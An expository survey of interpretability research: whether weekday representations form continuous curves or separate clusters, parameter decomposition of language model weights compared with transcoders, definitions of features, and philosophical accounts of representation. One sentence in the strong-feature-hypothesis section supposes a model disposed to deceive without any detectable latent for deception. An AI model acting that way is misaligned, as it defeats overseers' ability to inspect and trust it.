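Someone who thinks features are directions can argue that these curves don't require a new kind of feature. The weekday circle lies in a plane, so two directions with strengths cos(2π*n*/7) and sin(2π*n*/7) for day *n* describe it completely. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Someone who prefers local features can describe the same circle with seven latents, one per day. Gurnee and colleagues likewise treat their ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

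The descriptions lead to different expectations about points between the days. If the model uses a continuous circle, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning, some real text should produce it, and moving along the circle should change the model's behaviour gradually. If the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle, the gaps between them should be empty and the behaviour should change in jumps.

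The early evidence suggested that the circle was continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifted Mistral's activations slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" shifted them towards Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from one day to the next and found that the output probabilities changed smoothly along the way.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations steadily around the circle at layer 28, close to the output, the predictions changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Smooth changes near the output are weak evidence of a continuous feature, because little computation remains after that point.

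They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Times of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. In prompts that asked for a time, moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

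Uncertain wording, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activations inwards along the line from one day to the centre, so it didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. After the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words, the days in nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages formed seven clusters.

For weekdays, seven local features arranged in a circle seem to describe the model better than a continuous curve does. The test at layer 2 is less conclusive than the other tests, because researchers don't fully understand why a model is less sensitive to changes near some activations than near others. Weekdays also suit separate states unusually well, since there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour to future work.

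The character count is more likely to qualify as a curve. Ordinary text produces every count, and probes for the exact number were typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap instead of forming clusters. The attention heads also apply one transformation to the whole curve, and it works for any line width. A direct test would fit the curve using only some of the counts, calculate the activations for the rest and insert them into the model. If the model then broke lines in the right places, the curve would have predicted activations that a list of separately fitted local features could not.

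## Splitting a language model's weights instead of its activations

Directions, latents and curves all describe activations, which change with every input. The model's fixed weights compute each layer's activations from the previous layer's. A list of activation features can show that a model represents Texas after reading about Dallas, but not which weights produced that representation or which later weights use it. Some researchers therefore try to split up the weights instead.

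Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make one main objection to activation methods, which is that they often explain a substitute for the network. The graph of the Dallas prompt, for example, came from a transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained to stand in for Claude's hidden units. Such a substitute has its own weights and far more units, often of another kind, so it is hard to relate its latents to the original network's weights. This makes it difficult to edit a model's weights with predictable results, or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text.

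### Reading and writing directions

The weights between two layers form a matrix *W*, a table of numbers that turns a list of activations *h* into a new list, *Wh*. The simplest piece of such a matrix is a rank-one matrix, *uv*ᵀ. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is *u*ᵢ times *v*ⱼ, and the effect on *h* is

(*uv*ᵀ)*h* = (*v* · *h*) *u*

The piece takes the dot product of the input *h* with *v*, multiplies *u* by the result, and adds that to the output. Researchers say that it *reads* along *v* and *writes* along *u*. If *h* is perpendicular to *v*, the dot product is zero, so removing the piece makes no difference for that input.

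The triangle from the toy model of superposition splits up neatly in this way. Its matrix has the rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), and

*W* = (1, 0)*e*₁ᵀ + (−0.5, 0.87)*e*₂ᵀ + (−0.5, −0.87)*e*₃ᵀ

where *e*₁ reads only the first feature, *e*₂ only the second and *e*₃ only the third. When only the first feature is active, the network gives the same output without the other two pieces. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat pieces like these as the right answer for the toy model. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can't find them, because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

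Such a part of the weights is called a *parameter component*. A component can also combine several rank-one pieces, even from different layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that single pieces usually made sense on their own. Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs conditions for choosing among them.

### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements, and training enforces each of them mainly through a penalty.

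*The components add up exactly to the original weights, W.* Training penalises the squared difference between *W* and the sum of the components, and any difference that remains becomes an extra component.

*Few components are needed for any one input.* A second network takes the model's activations and gives every component a score *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. A score of 1 means the component must stay at full strength, and 0 means removing it should not affect the output. The penalty is the sum of the scores, each raised to the power *p*. During training, *p* falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the components with scores above zero.

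*Unneeded parts can be removed in any combination.* Training multiplies each component by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) *r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A component with a score of 1 keeps its full strength whatever *r* is. One with a score of 0 may stay, disappear or end up at any strength in between.

Removing all the unneeded components at once would be a simpler test, but a useless decomposition could pass it. One could invent a component for every training input that produces the right output for that input, and score it 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One last component would then make them all sum to the network's weights. Each input would need only one component, but the decomposition would reveal nothing about how the network works. This decomposition fails when training switches on arbitrary selections of the other components,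 because they interfere with the output.

*Each part is simple.* Without this requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. Restricting components to rank one helps, but a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that, for a component needed on *n* tokens, is proportional to *n* log₂(1 + *n*). Ignoring the constant factor, one component needed on 100 tokens adds about 666, while two components, each needed on 50 tokens, add about 567 in total, so splitting up the two jobs lowers the penalty.

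### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues' original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used slopes to estimate how much each component contributed to the network's output. It kept the *k* components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce that output on their own. In toy models of superposition, the components pointed in almost exactly the known directions (similarity above 0.99) but were about 7% to 11% too short.

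The method also found a component for each of 100 functions in a network with 50 hidden units. Bhagat and colleagues later traced this network's apparent advantage to accidental mixing of the features, so the right answer for this network is less certain than it seemed.

Each component used as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only when its settings, including *k*, were within a narrow range. Nobody knows the right *k* in advance for a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-sized components with rank-one pieces and the slopes with learned scores. The researchers tested the scores by removing random amounts of the unneeded components. The new version solved the earlier toy problems and two harder ones.

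*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then applied it to GPT-2 Small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing a single first-layer direction that was active on "Woods" made the model much less likely to predict "golf". The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport. For Bryant, the largest effect required suppressing directions for both his first and last names.

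Random removal rarely produces the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random removal alone, they could choose values of *r* that made the predictions worse than random ones. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for the most damaging values during training, much as adversarial training does with images.

They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They split its 24 matrices (excluding the tables that convert tokens to activations and back) into 38,912 components. Only about 10,000 of these ended up in use, and each token needed 205 on average.

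The original model's prediction error was 2.71. With all the components in place, it was 2.72. With only the components scoring above zero, it was 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. These components thus account for much of the model's behaviour but miss most of what it learned later in training.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders that replaced the hidden units in all four layers. For the same number of active parts, the components raised the prediction error less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting the parts. But the components had an advantage because they were trained on the model's final predictions, while standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on final predictions too, the components no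 longer did better.

Another test partly supports the complaint about substitutes. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the model's original activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The best of the transcoders trained on final predictions raised the error by 0.18 or 0.32 when tested under the condition they were trained in, but by 1.6 to 3.5 under the other condition. They had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors, which the original hidden units don't do. The components raised the error by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. Changing the condition had less effect on transcoders trained one layer at a time, so the problem depends partly on the training method.

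The components also showed little sign of the splitting that affects latents in larger dictionaries. As the researchers increased the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above). The number of transcoder latents in use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. In one pair of transcoders, 57% of the smaller one's latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for the components.

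The number of components is stable, but the components themselves match only partly between runs with different random starts. The average similarity between a component and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions, compared with 0.81 for standard single-layer transcoders.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components behind this prediction and used gradients to estimate how much each one influenced the others. Two paths through these components contributed most to the prediction.

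On one path, components in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Removing one component at the end of this path changed the model's top prediction to "his". On the other path, components respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. One of the first-layer components is polysemantic, responding to women's names but also to some scientific text, so splitting the weights doesn't guarantee that each part has a single meaning.

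Six components on these two paths are enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, but they don't completely explain the prediction, since the full model gives "her" a lower probability. Switching on the most damaging combination of the other components reduced the probability to below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 components, the probability stayed at 0.443 in the same kind of test. Many of the 150 probably suppress competing predictions, an effect that the six-component explanation leaves out.

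For "The prince lost", the equivalent set had 160 components, including 95 from the princess set. Another set of six was enough to predict "his", but its components were less specific to one gender. With only those six, the model also predicted "his" for the princess sentence. The model may therefore predict "his" unless something marks the person as female.

Components can also describe attention, which transcoders usually do not. Each attention layer in this model has six parallel heads, which researchers usually study one by one. In the second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token, and several others also attend to it somewhat. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single pair of components produced this behavior in all of these heads. When they removed one component of the pair, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly.

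### Editing a component by hand

Components are parts of the weights, so changing one changes the model permanently. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with the one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, ":o".

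They compared the edit with LoRA, a common way to train a small change to a matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. They also acknowledge that they picked this task because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons. Still, the edit shows that someone can use a component's meaning to decide how to change the weights.

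### Cost and other limits

The model has only four layers, which is very small for a language model, and the method takes a lot of computation. The network that scores the components has eight layers, each much wider than the model's layers. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model has. Nobody has explained how the scoring network works, although the removal tests check its scores.

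In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by looking only for components that process a chosen kind of input and leaving everything else in one large remainder. For CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed and altered memorised sequences with very little effect on how the model handled other inputs.

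The requirement about removing components in any combination also holds only roughly. A short search for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded components changed the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure, and a search 16 times as long changed them by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because with enough overlapping components a search can always find ones whose tiny interferences add up, just as an attacker does with the pixels of an image.

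Splitting the weights also doesn't explain what happens when several components feed into the same hidden unit, which applies a nonlinear function to their sum. The researchers' graphs estimate how strongly one component affects another on a given prompt, but they don't contain enough information to compute the model's output.

Components, like latents, need labels. Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write a label of about eight words for each component, based on up to 30 examples and some statistics. When the researchers inspected components on their own, they found mistakes in the labels. For example, the labels for two components left out that they respond mostly to tokens near the start of a text. The researchers consider components that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms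 exist outside toy networks.

### Tying weights back to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone don't determine how to split a matrix, and that activations can help. They train a sparse autoencoder and a set of rank-one components together, with one latent for each component. If latent *c* is active, *g*꜀ is 1 and its component contributes; otherwise *g*꜀ is 0. The output of the matrix for an input *x* is then approximately

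Σ *g*꜀ (*v*꜀ · *x*) *u*꜀

Training penalises errors in this output and in the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Each component therefore has an activation feature that indicates when the component is in use. Training also compares the result with the matrix's output, so the error doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

This made it possible to use much larger models, although the main comparison covered only one matrix in each. To test whether components were interpretable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four examples that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

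| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also removed the components with the strongest effect on a chosen activation feature and measured how much other features changed. In Qwen, removing these components was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random ones. With adversarial decomposition, it was no better targeted than removing random ones.

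These results are a serious problem for adversarial decomposition in larger models, but the tests suit methods that use activations. The editing test, for example, measures success by changes in an autoencoder's latents rather than in the model's answers. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirements that components add up to the weights and can be removed in any combination, because including them had mixed or negative effects on the scores. Those requirements were meant to stop a decomposition from becoming a substitute for the network. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula, so the complaint about substitutes partly applies to their method too. But they edited the model's actual weights, so the well-targeted results suggest that the components correspond to something in those weights.

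Cao and colleagues regard activations and weights as complementary. In one of their examples, from the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, a component active on names such as NBC and Fox reads activation features for news organisations. It interacts strongly with another component, which writes to features for news in general. The features describe the information before and after the step that the components describe.

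The company Goodfire, which employs several of the researchers behind adversarial decomposition, likewise says that components "imply a direct translation into activation space". In the toy model of superposition, the components' writing directions are the feature directions, so finding the components also finds the features.

The two approaches can still differ in what they include. Braun and colleagues expect components to ignore directions that have no effect later in the network. Suppose a model's activations carry the number of lines in a piece of code, but no later layer uses it. A probe could read the number and an autoencoder might have a latent for it, but an ideal decomposition of the weights wouldn't need a component that reads it. So a latent that no needed component reads could be a sign that the model carries information without using it.

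## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Researchers can get different lists of features from the same network by splitting its activations or its weights, or by using autoencoders of different widths. One list might be correct and the others approximations to it, or several might be acceptable for different purposes. Which of these is true depends partly on the definition of "feature", and researchers use several.

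### Definitions in use

When asked for a definition, interpretability researchers often say that features are the primitives of the network's algorithm, meaning the quantities its steps work on, like the variables in a computer program. This definition includes an internal count of how many times the network has repeated a step, even though nothing in the input corresponds to that count, and excludes anything that no step uses. It is hard to apply because nobody has a written-out version of the algorithm to check proposed features against. Even for modular addition, researchers had to revise their account of the middle layer, and the best-established examples of primitives come from small networks trained on tasks of that kind.

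In practice, many researchers call any recognisable property of the input a feature if they can find it inside the model and changing it there has a sensible effect on the output. This definition includes the Texas latents but not the counter.

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations, such as a direction or a curve, that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. A property that a probe can read but the model never uses is not causally relevant. They allow concepts that have no natural human description, but they also describe features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, so it is unclear whether the counter qualifies. They add that a feature need not be unique. For example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures that represent refusal.

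*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the loosest definition. It counts any subspace of the activation space (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) as a feature, and experiments have to show whether that feature means anything.

| Definition | Line count that no later layer uses | Internal step counter | Texas in the Dallas prompt |
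|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive of the algorithm | No | Yes | Only if the algorithm has a Texas step |
| Property of the input that people can manipulate | No | No | Yes |
| Predictive and causally relevant structure | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Any subspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Theoretical work often takes a list of features as given, as in the toy model of superposition, and doesn't address whether a network has one correct list. Only the first definition in the table gives a reason to expect a single correct list, and only if the network has a single algorithm.

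### Two features, four or twenty

Suppose a network sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One layer has two units. The first outputs 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second outputs 1 for an egg and −1 for a cube, so a blue egg gives (1, 1) and a red cube gives (−1, −1). The next layer scores "blue egg" by adding the two outputs, which gives 2 for a blue egg, 0 for a blue cube or a red egg, and −2 for a red cube.

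The obvious description of the layer has two features, colour and shape. Another has four features, one for each combination of colour and shape, with exactly one active at a time. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, but an autoencoder's sparsity penalty is lower for the second.

Intervening on the layer doesn't show which description is correct. If the layer is set to (0, 1), halfway between a blue egg and a red egg, both descriptions predict a tie between the two answers. The first describes this point as an egg of no particular colour, and the second as half a blue egg and half a red egg. The second description would be equally accurate even if an engineer had set the weights by hand with colour and shape in mind.

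Real pictures also differ in small ways, such as how furry the surface is, and the network may use these differences a little. A list of twenty features, one per picture, would capture all of these differences in a set of twenty pictures.

Each description has its uses. With colour and shape, one can predict the output for an unfamiliar combination. Even if the twenty pictures included no red eggs, one could work out that a red egg should give (−1, 1). The four types are useful for testing. Software testers divide possible inputs into classes that a program should treat alike and try a few from each, and one could test a network's resistance to attack in the same way. The list of twenty can't be used to predict the output for a twenty-first picture, but a list suits facts that a network has memorised one by one, such as celebrities' birthdays. A list also works when someone can check every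 input, as with the modular addition network, which has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

### The realist case

Realists think that a network has its own variables and that researchers should look for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. They argue that a network that handles new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and so must contain some structure that captures them. They call the ideal account of that structure the network's *ur-explanation* and hold that there is only one. In their account, an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

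This standard rules out some explanations. For example, the explanation that Llama finds the month six months after August by rotating a circle would be unfaithful even if it always gave the same answers as the model, because the model seems to add the numbers first. But the standard doesn't determine whether there are two features or four in the eggs and cubes example, because both descriptions match the activations exactly. A realist could add that the shorter description is the true one, in which case the features would be colour and shape.

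Some researchers also cite similarities between networks as evidence for realism. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the best-known version of this argument, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. Huh and colleagues found that larger and better models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that larger models also provide more opportunities for similarities to arise by chance. Correcting for this removed many of the reported effects, though some local similarities remained.

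Even if two models matched perfectly on which inputs are similar, this would be little evidence that they have the same features. Rotating all the activations of a layer leaves every similarity between inputs unchanged, so the models could match without having any directions in common.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the work on sparse autoencoders has relied, often implicitly, on what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*. As with the linear representation hypothesis, the weak version is that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong version adds that everything a network computes with is a direction, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If the strong version is true, a long enough list of labelled latents would describe a network completely, and one could check a model for dangerous features by going through the list.

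The two additions are independent. A counter might be a direction without matching anything in the input, and a property with a plain meaning might lie on a curve instead of along a direction. "A single meaning" is also vague, since it's unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of greyhounds, poodles and other breeds.

A more basic objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have *tacit* knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. A chess program may choose one move over another after a long search through possible continuations. It stores the choice as a value, but it may not store the reason the move is better. Adding an internal picture of the board wouldn't remove the need for tacit knowledge, because the program would still have to choose a move on that board. At some point it has to act without using a further representation of how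 to act.

Defenders can reply that a single pass through a language model is unlikely to contain a search like that, and that a choice must become explicit somewhere to affect the output. This reply is reasonable for choices but less so for goals. A bacterium behaves as if it aimed to reproduce, though nothing in it represents that aim. A model could likewise be disposed to deceive without having a latent for deception. Such checks could also fail because, as Barez and colleagues argue, an autoencoder or transcoder may lack a mechanism that the original model has.

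The strong hypothesis looks false in its simplest form. Claude's character count has to be represented by a curve in six dimensions, and no autoencoder of any width has produced a complete list of basic latents. The weak hypothesis is enough for studies like that of the Dallas prompt, which look for examples rather than a complete list.

### Circuits that read the same layer differently

Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop parameter decomposition, thinks that networks may well have features of their own but that these need not fit into one dictionary. In *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis*, he imagines a language model with a 50-dimensional space that contains directions for 1,000 animals and for 50 attributes, such as furriness and size. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while circuits that work out whether someone with allergies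 is at risk read the furriness direction.

A version with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let furriness be (1, 0) and size be (0, 1), and let "cat", which is furry and small, be (0.8, −0.6). When the model processes "cat", the activation is this last vector. A circuit that reads the activation along "cat" gets 1, one that reads along furriness gets 0.8, and one that reads along size gets −0.6. The model uses all three readings, so all three are features. But 1 × cat equals the whole activation, and so does 0.8 × furriness − 0.6 × size. Adding all three terms therefore gives (1.6, −1.2), which is twice the activation.

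Describing the full model's computation in terms of animals makes the elephant circuit simple but gives a circuit that reads size 1,000 small connections. Describing it in terms of attributes makes the size circuit simple but gives the elephant circuit 50 connections. A dictionary could list both sets at half strength, but then each circuit would appear to get half its input from the wrong set. The shortest description therefore differs from circuit to circuit, which makes it hard to use brevity to choose one correct set of features for the layer.

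Commenters on the post objected that the attributes are the real units, because this model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. It would represent an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes as the same point. One commenter suggested teaching the model how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. Old circuits would still respond to "grey and big", while new ones would respond to "grey and big and high-scoring", so the two would share no representation of an elephant.

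Bushnaq replied that an ordinary elephant direction could also shift during further training, so that old and new circuits read slightly different directions. The attributes may well be the building blocks, but so are single units, and describing the network only in terms of single units hides what the circuits do. The elephant direction is special because certain circuits read it.

The example is invented, so it shows only that such a network is possible. Bushnaq guesses that real cases are common, since there is little reason for separate circuits to use the same set of directions. He recommends finding the circuits first and then checking what they take as input. This is one argument for splitting the weights.

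### Explanatory pluralism

Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, and they reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and be explained in another by the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, a wider dictionary can split a San Francisco latent into eleven without either dictionary being wrong.

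The biological comparison is inexact because ion channels are parts of neurons, whereas two dictionaries describe the same layer at the same level and may divide it in ways that cut across each other. Pluralists also accept cross-cutting descriptions, but then they need to say when two descriptions are compatible and when one is mistaken.

According to Joshi and colleagues, evidence usually narrows the possible explanations to an *equivalence class*, a set that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a new kind of test can separate explanations that had seemed equivalent.

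How far one has to narrow the class depends on the task. Suppose an autoencoder finds the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in the layer for eggs and cubes, instead of the directions for colour and shape. A classifier can still recover colour by adding the two readings and multiplying the sum by 0.71. But editing the activation along the first direction changes both colour and shape. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification can work despite such mixing, that steering requires at least the right group of directions, and that editing a model's knowledge requires the individual directions.

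They also disagree with researchers who think that success on well-chosen practical tasks is enough. A method can succeed on a test for reasons that won't hold elsewhere, and knowing which alternatives the evidence has excluded helps predict when the method will fail. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, an experiment may show that changing a set of units alters a behaviour, while the paper calls those units *the* circuit for it.

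### The unit as a hypothesis, and the example of neuroscience

Hu and colleagues would let experiments decide the unit of analysis. A researcher who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the layer still carries the information without it, and one who finds a pattern across a whole layer should check whether a few units would be enough. They also recommend looking for what stays the same when conditions change. In some studies, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the parts that carried it out changed.

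People can test the disputed philosophical claim that a network has one correct set of features by checking whether the same features appear in different networks. The test is imperfect, because a feature that appears in only one of a hundred networks may still be a feature of that network.

Neuroscientists have changed their preferred unit of analysis more than once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the early focus on single units to the *neuron doctrine*, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. In the 1960s and 1970s, some neuroscientists proposed that single cells represent objects such as faces. Attention later moved to population coding, in which many cells carry information jointly, and then to how population activity changes over time. Hu and colleagues point out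 a similar shift in research on image classifiers, where researchers first found units that detect objects and later found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance.

Two examples from neuroscience show why the unit of study matters. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for information about a task and could still read that information from the rest of the population. In mice preparing a movement, researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, and its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. Apparently, either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers could not have learned this by studying one cell or one half alone.

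The history is a good reason not to assume that the current unit is the last one, but it isn't evidence that no unit is correct. The newer views also didn't simply refute the older ones, since later interventions confirmed that face-selective cells contribute to recognising faces.

The comparison with brains also has limits. Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and retrain the network from a new starting point, so they may be able to settle questions that remain open in brains. The individual coordinates of a language model's residual stream are arbitrary, unlike biological neurons, which are physical cells.

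### Doubts about the whole approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can explain a large model by breaking it into small parts. They note that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so a description short enough for a person to understand seems unlikely to capture what they do. It would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

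They add that the method's record is poor. In one study, the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in BERT followed a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used another dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

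The point about unusual cases is the strongest of these. Even for a four-layer model, the components that Bushnaq and colleagues found leave out most of what the model learned later in training, which presumably includes many rare cases. Still, an explanation can be useful without replacing the whole model. In the Texas experiment, the researchers predicted that replacing Texas with California would make the model answer "Sacramento", and it did.

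Williams and colleagues reject the criticism that mechanistic interpretability must reduce everything to the smallest parts, because mechanisms exist at many levels. Hendrycks and Hiscott also support looking inside models. They recommend *representation engineering*, which finds patterns across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. This approach depends on something very like the weak feature hypothesis, and its users also need to know whether an "honesty" direction really represents honesty.

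### What makes a direction stand for cats

Even if everyone agrees that a certain direction in an image model is a feature, they still have to decide whether it represents cats, cat-shaped things or something else. Philosophers have long asked the same question about brain states, and their answers suggest different experiments.

One answer looks at causes: a state represents whatever it carries information about. *Information* here has a precise sense. If *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, measured in bits, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known, then

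*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) links this family of theories to probing, which tests whether activations carry information about the world. For example, a set of 100 photographs might contain 45 of cats, 5 of toy cats and 50 of other things. If the direction is active for all the cats and toy cats and nothing else, it carries 1 bit of information about whether something is cat-shaped and 0.76 bits about whether it is a cat. Without the toy cats, the two properties would coincide and a probe couldn't separate them. A useful experiment therefore includes photographs of things that have only one of the two properties, such as toy cats and cats curled into a ball.

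A purely causal theory, in which a state represents whatever causes it, has trouble explaining how a state can misrepresent something. Landau and Keren explain this difficulty, Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*, with the example of a state that dogs normally cause but that a horse in poor light can also cause. Under the theory, the state represents "dog or horse in poor light", so its occurrence in response to the horse is not a mistake. By the same reasoning, a direction's response to toy cats could never be a mistake.

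A second answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together are enough for representation: the state carries information about a property, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available where it was printed. Someone finding their way uses only the information about the streets, so that is what the map represents for them.

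Researchers could apply this to the cat direction in a model that takes images and text by strengthening the direction and checking several outputs. If the model becomes more likely to say that the thing in the picture purrs and needs feeding, later layers are using the direction as a sign of a cat. If only its descriptions of the outline change, "cat-shaped" fits better. Removing the direction is less informative because it would remove the information about both cats and cat shapes. Williams and colleagues cite a related argument by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that repeatedly removing whatever a probe can read doesn't distinguish the proposed content from other properties that go with it.

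Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. A map is still a map even if the person using it always holds it upside down and reliably gets lost. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, by contrast, ties representation to success, so that correct representation helps explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation helps explain why it fails.

A third answer is that what a state represents depends on its function. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of a frog, where a state in the brain represents a fly if its biological function is to help the frog survive by catching flies. A frog that snaps at something else has made a mistake. Landau and Keren describe the standard objection, Donald Davidson's "Swampman", in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a person. The copy works just as the person does but has no evolutionary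 history, so on this theory its thoughts are about nothing. Shea accepts that this is true at first but argues that Swampman's states would gain content as he learned from feedback.

Training can play a part in networks similar to that of evolution in animals. If the cat direction grew because it reduced errors on photographs labelled "cat", then detecting cats is plausibly its function, and responding to a toy cat is an error. Researchers could test this by following the direction through training to see which examples strengthened it. They could also retrain the network with toy cats labelled as toys. If the original training set had no photographs that separated cats from cat-shaped things, the training history gives no reason to call the direction "cat" rather than "cat-shaped thing", and it may have no more precise content.
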